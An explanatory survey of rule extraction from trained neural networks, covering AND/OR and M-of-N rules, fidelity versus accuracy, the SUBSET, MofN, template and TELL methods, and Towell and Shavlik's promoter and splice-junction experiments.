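# Rule extraction from neural networks and its relation to AND/OR circuits of sub-classifiers

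## What does it mean to read a neural network as logic?

Rule extraction derives if-then rules that reproduce, exactly or nearly, what a trained neural network does. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, often thousands or millions of them, and studying them may not reveal why it puts two similar cases in different classes. People can dispute a rule such as "if the patient has a fever and no vaccination, order the test" in a way they can't dispute a table of numbers. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to a 1988 paper by Gallant. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers from the decades since and found that work surged in the 1990s, then declined, with interest returning in recent years.

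Early researchers had practical objections to networks they could not explain. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explaining their output. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik argued in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that people can hardly be confident in a network that addresses a real-world problem if nobody can explain its decisions, and that opacity makes it difficult to transfer what a network has learned to related problems.

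Transfer was important to the builders of expert systems, which are programs that reason from a stored base of rules. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) reports that filling the rule base was usually the hardest part of building such a system, because knowledge engineers had trouble getting the rules out of human experts. A network trained on past cases might supply them instead. Gallant's medical diagnosis system had units that stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and it could print if-then rules to support a conclusion. Baron reports that doctors found the rules "reasonable", but not every rule was pertinent. Gallant offered the system as an aid to knowledge engineers rather than a replacement for them.

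### Units, layers and boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class. With two classes, its output can be read as True or False. The input is a list of numbers, which may be measurements, pixel brightnesses, or 1s and 0s that stand for True and False.

A neural network builds its classifier out of many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A threshold unit outputs 1 if this weighted sum exceeds its bias and 0 otherwise. For example, a threshold unit with three inputs, weights of 2, 2 and −1, and a bias of 3 outputs 1 for (1, 1, 0), where the weighted sum is 4, and 0 for (1, 1, 1), where it is 3. If each input can only be 0 or 1, (1, 1, 0) is the only one of the eight possible combinations that produces a 1.

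Many authors move the bias to the other side and write it as a constant added to the sum. Let z be the weighted sum plus that constant, so z = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 3 for this unit. The unit outputs 1 whenever z is above 0.

The sudden jump from 0 to 1 makes threshold units hard to train with the standard method, which adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the error. A small change usually leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged. The networks in the early rule-extraction papers therefore tend to use a smooth substitute, the sigmoid, which outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, but far from zero it is almost a threshold unit, with an output of about 0.007 at z = −5 and about 0.993 at z = 5.

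Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). The unit is off, with output 0, when z is negative, and it outputs z when z is positive. An active unit can output 0.1 or 40, so it is less obvious how to treat it as a statement that is either True or False.

A network's units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. A network with no hidden layer and a single output is a linear classifier, which labels an input True when z is at least 0. With two inputs, the points where z = 0 form a straight line, and the classifier labels every point on the line or on one side of it True. With three inputs, the points where z = 0 form a plane. For any number of inputs, the region labeled True is called a half-space.

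The decision boundary is where the label changes. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2020) labels an input True when the network's output is at least 0, so the boundary lies where the output is exactly 0. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, while a network with hidden layers can have a bent one.

Reading a neural network as logic means finding a logical statement that gives the same label as the network for every input. For example, suppose a network takes a refrigerator's temperature x in degrees Celsius. It has two hidden ReLU units, max(0, x − 4) and max(0, 4 − x), and outputs 1 minus their sum. The label is True when the output is at least 0. At 4.5 degrees the output is 0.5, so the label is True, and at 7 degrees the output is −2, so the label is False. The network gives True from 3 to 5 degrees and False everywhere else, so its labels always match the statement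 "x ≥ 3 AND x ≤ 5". Each half of this statement is a linear classifier. Such a statement may not be visible in the hidden units, which in this network both switch on or off at 4 rather than at 3 or 5.

### Rules and circuits

"p AND q" is True when both p and q are True, "p OR q" is True when at least one of them is, and "NOT p" is True when p is False. A propositional rule combines True/False conditions, called antecedents, using these connectives and concludes with a class or an intermediate concept. The threshold unit with weights 2, 2 and −1 is equivalent to the rule "IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ THEN True".

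A measurement like temperature is neither True nor False, so a rule usually tests it with a condition such as "x ≤ 5". El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe oblique rules, in which each condition is a linear inequality over several inputs, for example "2x₁ + 3x₂ < 7", and is therefore itself a linear classifier.

The standard form for a flat set of rules for one class is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs in which each AND is one way to qualify for the class. DNF is easy to read when it is short, but some simple rules are long when written this way. An M-of-N rule, for example, fires when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives the example of 2-of-{a, NOT b, c}, which in DNF becomes (a AND NOT b) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT b AND c). A 5-of-10 rule needs 252 ANDs. AND and OR are themselves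 the extremes of the M-of-N family, since N-of-N requires every condition and 1-of-N requires at least one. Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm searches a network for rules of this type.

A logical circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT steps in which the result of one step can be an input to several others. Towell and Shavlik use a small rule base that has this layered character. In it, A holds if B and C both hold. B holds if H is false, and it also holds if F is false and G is true. C holds if I and J are both true. Flattening these rules into DNF removes the intermediate concepts B and C and leaves

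(NOT H AND I AND J) OR (NOT F AND G AND I AND J).

The two conditions that defined C now occur twice. This repetition adds little here, but it can make a rule set much larger. Suppose there are ten True/False inputs, and the label should be True when an odd number of them are True. A DNF for this needs 512 ANDs, each with all ten conditions in it. A circuit can take the inputs one at a time and keep a single intermediate result p, which is True if an odd number of the inputs so far are True. It combines p with the next input q as (p AND NOT q) OR (NOT p AND q), and nine such steps complete the calculation. Each step uses p twice but computes it only once. A flat rule set has nowhere to store p, so it has to repeat everything that went into p wherever p would have appeared.

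### Faithful rules and accurate rules

Once somebody has extracted a set of rules, there are two different standards to hold it to. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct class. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Zhou writes the two definitions side by side, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the correct labelling:

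fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The table below shows an invented example with ten inputs, a network that is wrong on three of them (4, 5 and 10), and three candidate rule sets.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | T | T | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | F | | |
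| Network | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | 70% | |
| Rule set A | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | 70% | 100% |
| Rule set B | T | T | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | F | 100% | 70% |
| Rule set C | F | F | T | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | 70% | 40% |

Rule set A is perfectly faithful to the network, so it repeats the network's mistakes on three inputs. Rule set B gives the correct label on every input, so it misdescribes the network on those three. When the network is wrong, rules cannot both match its output and give the correct label, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Perfectly faithful rules are therefore exactly as accurate as the network.

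Rule set C is exactly as accurate as the network, but it gives the network's answer on only four inputs out of ten because the two make mistakes on different inputs. When an experiment finds that rules match a network's accuracy, that result is, on its own, weak evidence that the rules describe the network.

Zhou proposed separating two goals that he thought the field had confused. Someone who uses the network only as a tool for getting an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand how the network works should ignore accuracy. He considered the readable classifier the field's main goal and understanding secondary. Reading a network as logic reverses that priority, so rule set A is better than rule set B for this purpose.

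Researchers usually measure fidelity on a finite set of test examples, as Craven and Shavlik did, so a rule that scores 100% may still disagree with the network on other inputs. The refrigerator rule has a stronger guarantee because the algebra covers every temperature.

Comprehensibility, the ease with which a person can understand the rules, is harder to measure. Researchers commonly count the rules and the antecedents in each. Craven and Shavlik, whose method produces decision trees (branching sequences of tests) instead of lists of rules, acknowledged the difficulty and used size as a proxy. They counted the branching points in each tree and the symbols in its tests, with an M-of-N test counting as N symbols. Size is a reasonable proxy as long as the individual conditions mean something to the reader. It is a poor one for an oblique condition that weighs several hundred pixels against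 each other, because this counts as a single condition even though hardly anyone could put it into words.

### Ways of getting the rules

The field's vocabulary comes from a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, which compares methods by the form of their rules, how much they use the network's interior (translucency), their portability to other networks and training procedures, the quality of their rules, and the computing effort they require. Quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if those from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by translucency.

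A decompositional method derives rules from the weights and activations of individual units, then combines them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its output. A pedagogical method uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. For the refrigerator network, a pedagogical method would test many temperatures, find that the label changes at 3 and 5, and write down the rule. A decompositional method would start with two hidden units that both switch at 4 and have to work out how their outputs combine.

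Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch describes one such method, DEDEC, which uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance and then runs an ordinary rule-learning program on selected cases.

Early decompositional methods treated every unit as either fully on or fully off. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun objected that a single hidden unit in many networks has no clear logical meaning, because the network spreads each concept over several units. Pedagogical methods avoid this problem. Craven and Shavlik's program, Trepan, uses only the network's outputs, and they noted that it would work equally well on other opaque classifiers. But sampled outputs provide no direct evidence about inputs that were not tested.

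The first question about extracted rules is how closely they matched their networks, how large those networks could be, and whether a person could still read the result. More recently, Snyder and Vishwanath showed that any ReLU classifier in which every unit receives the whole of the previous layer is exactly equivalent to a circuit of ANDs and ORs over linear classifiers. The steps inside that circuit are sub-classifiers, True/False functions of the input that lead up to the network's label. An extracted rule with intermediate concepts looks much like such a circuit, and the second question is how similar the two are.

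## How can a single unit be rewritten as AND/OR rules?

A threshold unit with three True/False inputs has eight input combinations, so a person can check them all and write down the rule. Twenty inputs give over a million combinations, and 40 give over a trillion. Decompositional methods use the unit's weights to find rules without checking every combination.

### Treating units as on or off

Most of these methods assume that every unit in a trained network has an output close to 0 or close to 1, an assumption that *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) spells out. Each link then contributes either its full weight or nothing, depending on whether the unit it comes from is on or off. Extracting rules becomes a search for sets of links whose weights guarantee that the sum exceeds the bias, whatever the other links contribute.

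True/False inputs meet this assumption exactly, but sigmoid hidden units meet it only when z is far from zero. Towell and Shavlik didn't consider this a serious restriction, because a steeper sigmoid behaves more like a threshold unit. At z = 0.5, for example, the standard sigmoid outputs 0.62, while one that is five times as steep outputs 0.92.

Small differences between the units' outputs and 0 or 1 can still add up. Suppose 20 hidden units each output 0.1, and each has a link of weight 2 to a unit with a bias of 3. A rule that treats all 20 as off assumes a sum of 0, but the true sum is 4, which exceeds the bias.

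A second assumption is that training does not change what the hidden units stand for. Towell and Shavlik built their networks with KBANN, a program that translates an existing set of if-then rules into units and weights, and then trained them on examples. Most hidden units therefore started out as named concepts, and an extracted rule can keep those names if the units still stand for the same concepts after training. If they don't, the rule may still describe the unit correctly, but its names will be misleading.

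### Subset search

*Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (Saito and Nakano, 1988) and *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) describe early searches of this kind. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a common name for neural network research at the time. Fu's algorithm could also produce disconfirming rules, which rule out a conclusion, and Fu tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik called the general approach the subset method and wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline for a new algorithm.

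The simplest subset search tries single conditions, then pairs, then larger sets. It turns every sufficient set into a rule and then deletes any rule that a shorter one covers. Inputs with positive weights appear in the rules unchanged, while those with negative weights appear with a NOT because they help activate the unit only when they are off.

Suppose unit A has a bias of 3, links of weight 2 from B, C and D, and a link of weight −2 from E. A set of conditions is sufficient if the sum exceeds 3 even in the worst case, with every other positively weighted input off and every other negatively weighted input on. B and C are not sufficient, because the sum is only 4 − 2 = 2 when D is off and E is on. Every other pair drawn from B, C, D and NOT E also has a worst-case sum of 2. Any three of these conditions guarantee a sum of at least 4, so they are sufficient.

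The search therefore finds five rules. The rule with all four conditions is redundant, since "B AND C AND D" already covers every case in which it applies. Four rules remain:

- IF B AND C AND D THEN A
- IF B AND C AND NOT E THEN A
- IF B AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF C AND D AND NOT E THEN A

Each rule picks three conditions from the same list of four, so the single M-of-N rule "IF 3 of {B, C, D, NOT E} THEN A" can replace them all.

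SUBSET finds the same rules in two stages. It first finds sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the bias. For each of these sets, it then finds any minimal sets of negative links strong enough to cancel the excess.

| Positive set | Sum | Excess over the bias | Veto | Rule for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 4 | 1 | E | B AND C AND NOT E |
| B, D | 4 | 1 | E | B AND D AND NOT E |
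| C, D | 4 | 1 | E | C AND D AND NOT E |
| B, C, D | 6 | 3 | none | B AND C AND D |

The last row shows why the first stage can't keep only the smallest positive sets. {B, C, D} contains {B, C}, but unlike {B, C}, it keeps the unit on even when E is on. Without it, the rules would miss the case where all four inputs are on.

A positive set can have several vetoes. If its total weight exceeds the bias by 3 and the unit has three negative links of weight −2, any two of those links form a veto, because together they turn the unit off. SUBSET then creates an intermediate condition, Z, which is True when at least one veto is complete, and writes the rule as "IF the positive set AND NOT Z". A single unit can therefore produce a small layered circuit instead of a flat list.

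In subset search, the number of sets doubles with every additional link. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik called an exhaustive search impossible to implement, and every practical version limits the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule, but still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units.

A limit on antecedents can also exclude rules needed to describe the unit. A unit that computes 5-of-10 has no sufficient set of four conditions, so a search with Saito and Nakano's limit would find no rules for it. For one of their DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that even the smallest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 sets.

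They limited the number of rules instead. SUBSET stops after a fixed number of positive sets per unit and a fixed number of vetoes per positive set. With limits of 20 and 4, for example, a unit could yield at most 20 × (1 + 4) = 100 rules, counting the rules that define each Z. Their settings gave about 300 rules for each of their two DNA problems, and they noted that a more accurate copy of the network would generally need many more.

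### How large the rules can get

Some units have no short DNF, so a better search would not solve the whole problem. For example, a majority vote over 21 inputs is a unit with 21 weights of 1 and a bias of 10. It turns on when at least 11 inputs are on, so its M-of-N rule is "11 of these 21". In DNF it needs 352,716 ANDs, one for each way of choosing 11 inputs out of 21. Each AND has 11 conditions, so the full rule set contains almost 3.9 million conditions.

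No smaller DNF exists, because each set of 11 inputs needs its own AND. When exactly 11 inputs are on, at least one AND must be True, and it must require all 11 of those inputs. If it left one out, it would stay True when that input turned off, even though only 10 would then be on. An AND that requires these 11 inputs can't be True for a different set of exactly 11.

A circuit that stores intermediate counts needs far fewer steps for the same vote. Let T(i, j) be True if at least j of the first i inputs are on. Then

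T(i, j) = T(i − 1, j) OR (T(i − 1, j − 1) AND xᵢ).

Building T(21, 11) takes at most 21 × 11 = 231 of these steps, each with one AND and one OR. An M-of-N rule avoids the long list differently, by adding counting to the rule language.

M-of-N conditions also shorten statements that no single unit can compute. Towell and Shavlik used an artificial benchmark in which an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. A single threshold unit can't represent this, because the third condition would need a positive weight to raise the sum above the bias when only the first condition is on, and a negative weight to bring the sum back down when the first two are on. In DNF the statement takes 15 rules with six antecedents each. With M-of-N conditions it takes one rule, "at least 2 of the six AND NOT at least 3 of the six", which two units together can compute.

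### The six steps of MofN

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules often amounted to an M-of-N rule, as the four rules for unit A do, so they designed MofN to search for such rules directly. MofN treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. If three links all have a weight of about 6, only the number of their inputs that are on matters.

The example unit has seven incoming links, three with weights near 6 and four with weights near 1. MofN processes it in six steps.

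1. Cluster the links. Each link starts in a cluster of its own, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest weights until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The example ends up with one cluster of three links and one of four.

2. Average the weights. Every link in a cluster receives the cluster's average weight, which is 6.1 for the three strong links and 1.1 for the four weak ones.

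3. Eliminate clusters that don't matter. The four weak links can add at most 4.4. With one strong input on, the largest possible sum is 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, and with two strong inputs on, the smallest possible sum is 12.2. If the bias is at least 10.5 and below 12.2, the weak links can never decide the outcome, and MofN deletes them.

4. Re-optimize the biases. The first three steps can change when a unit turns on, and the error rate may rise significantly as a result. MofN freezes the remaining weights, makes the sigmoid at least five times as steep, and retrains only the biases. The example doesn't need this step.

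5. Extract a rule. The program writes each unit's remaining weights and bias as a weighted rule. With the bias of 10.9 that Towell and Shavlik used in 1991, the example becomes "6.1 × (the number of strong inputs that are on) > 10.9".

6. Simplify the rule. Since one strong input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, the weighted rule reduces to 2-of-3.

The elimination step depends on the exact bias. If the bias were 10, one strong input and all four weak ones would total 10.5 and turn the unit on, so deleting the weak cluster would lose this case.

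MofN also has a second, less strict test for deleting clusters. It removes each cluster's contribution in turn on the training examples and keeps the cluster only if this switches the unit on or off for at least one example. With a bias of 10, the weak cluster matters only when exactly one strong input and all four weak inputs are on. If this combination never occurs in the training data, the test deletes the cluster, and the rule is then wrong about a case that might come up later.

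Simplification becomes more complicated when several clusters survive. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that turns on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.0.

Two inputs from the first group are enough, because 10.2 exceeds 10.0. One from the first group needs two from the second, for a sum of 12.1, since with only one it reaches just 8.6. With none from the first group, all three from the second are necessary, and they give 10.5. The weighted rule thus becomes three rules without any weights:

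- 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- 1 of {B, C, D, E} AND 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- X AND Y AND Z

In DNF, these would be 6, 12 and 1 ANDs, or 19 in total. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted rule as it is. The result is then still a linear inequality. It has fewer terms than the original unit, but a reader has to calculate it rather than just read it.

### What MofN gives up

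MofN is much faster than subset search. Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET's running time as exponential in the number of links per unit and MofN's as approximately cubic. Doubling the links from 20 to 40 multiplies a cubic running time by 8, but it multiplies the number of subsets by about a million.

The cubic figure is an estimate because it comes from retraining the biases, which uses the standard network training method and has no exact running time. Towell and Shavlik cite Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that in practice this method takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of links. They expected the retraining to be quick, because by that point the network usually has less than a tenth of its original links and only the biases change. Clustering takes time proportional to the square of the number of links per unit, and the time for the other steps that can be analyzed grows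 more slowly with that number.

Towell and Shavlik considered SUBSET's individual rules often easier to understand than MofN's, but SUBSET produces so many that MofN's rule sets are usually easier to understand as a whole. In their DNA experiments, MofN's rules also matched the networks more closely than SUBSET's did.

MofN is fast because it changes the network before writing any rules. Its fifth step accurately describes only the altered network. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 3.1 and 2.9, and a bias of 3. It turns on exactly when the first input is on, so the correct rule is "IF x₁". MofN merges the two weights because they are only 0.2 apart, setting both to 3.0. The inputs are then interchangeable, so the unit can compute "x₁ AND x₂" or "x₁ OR x₂", depending on the bias, but no bias can make it compute "x₁" alone.

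How often this happens depends on how neatly the weights cluster. KBANN networks start with large weights on the links that encode the original rules and small weights on all other links, and Towell and Shavlik found that training left the weights in loose clusters. They restricted MofN to such networks because networks that start from random weights violate its assumptions.

Alexander and Mozer raised other objections to MofN in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. They argued that MofN needs a lot of computation, that it relies on having a fixed set of training examples, and that many of its rules remain numerical inequalities. One rule they quoted, from a DNA network, weighs seven groups of conditions against a threshold. They still expected MofN to be more accurate than their own method, which looks for the simplest rule close to a unit's weights.

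Their method compares the unit's weights with templates. The template for an M-of-N rule gives a weight of p to each plain condition, −p to each negated one and 0 to every other input. The constant added to the sum is p × (0.5 + the number of negated conditions − M). For "3 of {B, C, D, NOT E}" the weights are p, p, p and −p, and the constant is −1.5p. Setting p to 2 gives weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a constant of −3, which match unit A. Real units rarely fit so well, so for each template the program picks the value of p that brings it closest to the actual weights, and then it chooses the closest template.

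A unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules, and one with 20 has over 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer avoided checking most of them by coding False as −1 instead of 0. With this coding, they needed at most one template for each choice of M and N, built from the N largest weights regardless of sign. That leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

The templates also offer a rough check on the on-or-off assumption. A small p means the unit's output probably falls in the gradual part of the sigmoid, where treating it as True or False is least reliable. The distance between the template and the real weights indicates how much the rule leaves out. MofN has no equivalent built-in measure, although its rules can be compared with the network on test examples.

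### Sorted search and TELL

Unlike clustering and templates, a complete subset search gives the unit's exact rule. Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *A search technique for rule extraction from trained neural networks*, observed that sorting a unit's weights makes it possible to skip part of the search.

The benefit is easiest to see when all the weights are positive. Suppose the search adds weights from largest to smallest and stops as soon as the sum is high enough. The sum was too low before the search added the last weight, which is the smallest in the set. Removing any other weight would lower the sum by at least as much, so each set found this way is minimal and there are no redundant rules to delete afterwards.

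*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) introduces TELL, a type of network layer designed around this search. TELL has no negative weights, so turning on another input can never turn a unit off. With True/False inputs, a unit is on exactly when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than −b, where b is the constant added to the sum. Each minimal set of inputs that passes this test forms an AND, and joining these ANDs with OR gives the unit's exact rule.

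AIhub's *TELL* (2025), written by the layer's first author, uses the example of a unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a constant of −2.5. The search starts with the largest weight. Since 5 is more than 2.5, x₁ is sufficient by itself, and the search can skip every other set that contains it. A weight of 2 is too small alone, but x₂ and x₃ together give 4, which is enough. The rule is "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)". It isn't a plain M-of-N rule, because x₁ counts for more than the other two.

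A layer without negative weights would normally be unable to express NOT. Ragno and colleagues solve this by giving the layer a second copy of every input with True and False swapped. The same trick works on an ordinary unit after training. In unit A, −2E equals 2 × (NOT E) − 2, so the unit turns on when

2B + 2C + 2D + 2 × (NOT E) > 5.

Three of the four conditions give 6 and two give only 4, which is 3-of-4 again. SUBSET's separate search for vetoes becomes unnecessary.

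Any threshold unit with True/False inputs can be rewritten this way, so positive weights alone cannot make the search short. The 21-input majority vote has only positive weights but still has 352,716 minimal sets. Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes exponential time in the worst case. The search stays manageable in practice because training leaves each unit with few weights that matter.

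Training encourages sparsity in two ways. First, each weight is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a positive scale, and the training objective includes a penalty that pushes the gates towards 0. Second, after a certain number of training rounds, the program deletes all weights below a chosen percentile and continues to train the rest, which can then adapt to the deletions. MofN, by contrast, retrains only the biases after removing clusters.

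Measurements require an extra step. TELL learns a cut-off for each one and passes on a value near 1 above the cut-off and near 0 below it. Ragno and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five measurements, where the correct rule was

(x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.2) OR (x₁ > 0.5 AND x₃ > 0.7).

The best of 15 trained models produced the right structure, with cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The guarantee of an exact rule no longer strictly applies, because the values are only near 1, not exactly 1. An extra penalty during training pushes these values towards 0 or 1, but not all the way.

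Ragno and colleagues compared TELL with logic explained networks, a family of networks whose rules come from a truth table that a program builds after training. One test used 90 True/False features of intensive-care patients to predict who would recover. TELL and four versions of the older approach had accuracies between 77% and 79%, but their fidelity varied much more. It was 96% for TELL and ranged from 58% to 91% for the others. (Their fidelity score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that the rules reproduce with the share of the rules' positive answers that are right about the model.)

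Each unit in TELL has an exact rule, but TELL's score is below 100% because the model has a separate output for each class and the experimenters scored the rules against its overall prediction. When they compared each output with its own rule, the two matched perfectly on all four of their real-world datasets.

They also applied TELL to a bird-recognition task with 200 species, using 768 features from an existing image network. Extracting the rules took about 59 seconds. The more readable final layer lowered accuracy from the original network's 84.8% to 82.3%. They warn that highly complex datasets could still lead to many rules and long extraction times.

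SUBSET and MofN work on a trained network, while TELL must either be part of the network from the start or approximate part of it. Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) used a TELL layer as an approximation in a procedure for explaining graph neural networks, which process linked data such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The rules then describe the TELL layer, so their fidelity to the original network depends on how good the approximation is.

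## How well did the rules match the networks in the DNA experiments?

The best-documented early success of rule extraction is Towell and Shavlik's 1993 study, which introduced the full version of MofN. They extracted rules from networks for two problems in molecular biology and compared them with the correct labels, the networks' own answers, and rules from three programs that used no network. They chose these problems because each came with both classified examples and a roughly correct set of expert rules, which few real-world problems did.

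### How KBANN turns rules into a network

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, describes how the method of the same name (KBANN) translates expert rules directly into a network. Facts in the rules become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. The rule "IF minus35 AND minus10 THEN contact", for example, becomes a hidden unit called contact with strong links from the hidden units minus35 and minus10. If both links have a weight of 4 and the bias is 6, contact turns on only when minus35 and minus10 are both on.

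When several rules share a conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and makes the conclusion an OR over those units, because a single threshold unit cannot always represent all the rules. Suppose A holds if B and C are true, or if D and E are true. In a single threshold unit for A, the weights of B and C would have to add up to more than the bias, and so would those of D and E. But the weights of B and D must not add up to more than the bias, and neither must those of C and E. The first two sums have the same total as the last two, so no weights can meet all four requirements.

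At this stage the network gives the same answers as the expert rules. KBANN then adds input units for features the rules don't use, links of weight zero between neighboring levels, and small random changes to all the weights. These additions let the network learn patterns that the experts missed. After training, MofN or SUBSET extracts a new set of rules from the network, using the hidden units' original names, such as minus35.

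Hidden units that start without a name are harder to interpret. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added such units to a KBANN network because the expert rules lacked concepts it needed. They connected each new unit to 20 neighboring positions in the DNA and, having no concept to name it after, labeled it by those positions, as in "E/I[−20..−1]". The new units' outputs were also less likely to be near 0 or 1, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen the sigmoid during training before MofN could approximate the units. The resulting rules were short, with at most six conditions in the printed examples, and fairly stable. Fourteen of the 20 conditions in those examples reappeared in at least six of the nine other training runs.

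### The two DNA problems

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds and starts the expression of a gene. Each example in the first problem is a string of 57 nucleotides, written with the letters A, G, T and C. The network has one input unit for each possible letter at each position, 228 in total. The dataset has 53 known promoters and 53 non-promoters. Towell and Shavlik cut the non-promoters at random from a viral DNA fragment that does not bind the protein.

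The 14 starting rules came from the biological literature. They require a promoter to have both "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires minus35 and minus10, two binding sites named after their approximate distance from where the gene's transcription begins. Conformation is meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix. Each binding site has four alternative rules, as does conformation, and each of these rules lists exact letters at exact positions. None of the 106 examples satisfied the rules, so the rules classified every example as a non-promoter and were right half the time.

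The second problem concerns splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when making a protein. Each example has 60 nucleotides and belongs to one of three classes: a boundary where a superfluous section starts (E/I), a boundary where one ends (I/E), or neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples because of processing limits.

The 21 starting rules for this problem were right on 61% of the examples, largely because they classified most examples as "neither". They recognized 40% of the I/E boundaries and only 3% of the E/I boundaries. One of the rules, which are listed in the file *The Domain Theory (for recognizing splice junctions)*, is already an M-of-N rule that requires C or T in at least six of ten positions shortly before an I/E boundary.

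To test the rules on unseen examples, the researchers split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They repeated this tenfold cross-validation ten times.

The three programs without a network were EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS. EITHER edits the expert rules directly until they fit the training examples. C4.5 builds decision trees from the examples and converts the trees to rules, without using the expert rules. LINUS runs C4.5 with extra inputs that record which of the expert rules' conclusions hold for each example. The figures for EITHER came from an earlier thesis. They covered only the promoter problem because EITHER could not handle rules containing NOT.

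### Accuracy on unseen examples

On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those of SUBSET and the three other programs, which all performed about equally. MofN's rules and the networks did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

On splice junctions, MofN no longer had an advantage over its strongest competitors: C4.5, LINUS, MofN and the networks were statistically indistinguishable, and only SUBSET was clearly worse. C4.5 did this without expert rules or a network, and its rule sets were easier to read by Towell and Shavlik's own measures. Someone who only wanted an accurate, readable classifier for this task would have had little reason to train a network and extract rules from it.

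SUBSET did poorly partly because its search was limited. With this study's settings, it extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the experts' original sets and about as many antecedents. However, Towell and Shavlik counted MofN's rules before the simplification step, which can split one weighted rule into as many as five, so the comparison somewhat favors MofN.

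### Agreement with the networks

Towell and Shavlik also measured the fidelity of the rules on the training examples, and split the results by whether the network's answer was correct.

| Problem | Method | Overall agreement | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
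| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The first row is slightly inconsistent. Overall agreement averages the cases where the network is right with those where it is wrong, so it should lie between 0.10 and 0.98. Either at least one of the three numbers is slightly off, or the researchers calculated them differently.

The last column matters most for reading a network as logic. MofN's rules repeated only about a tenth of the networks' errors on promoters and under a third on splice junctions. This barely shows in the overall percentages because the networks made few errors on their training examples. For MofN on splice junctions, the three figures imply that the networks misclassified around 3% of the 900 training examples in each run, or roughly 30.

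The promoter problem has only two classes, so whenever the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules are right. MofN's rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the networks' errors on these examples. Correcting errors helps the rules classify sequences but makes them less useful for explaining the network. If a biologist wanted to know why the network had mistaken a particular sequence for a promoter, the rules would usually classify it as a non-promoter, which would not explain the mistake.

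Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between the rules and the networks to the combined effect of many weak links that the rules leave out. If weak links were decisive in many of the networks' errors, that could explain why the rules often failed to reproduce them. MofN's bias retraining may also contribute, because standard training fits the biases to the correct labels rather than to the original network's answers. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, since SUBSET retrains nothing and reproduced only 24% and 38% of the errors.

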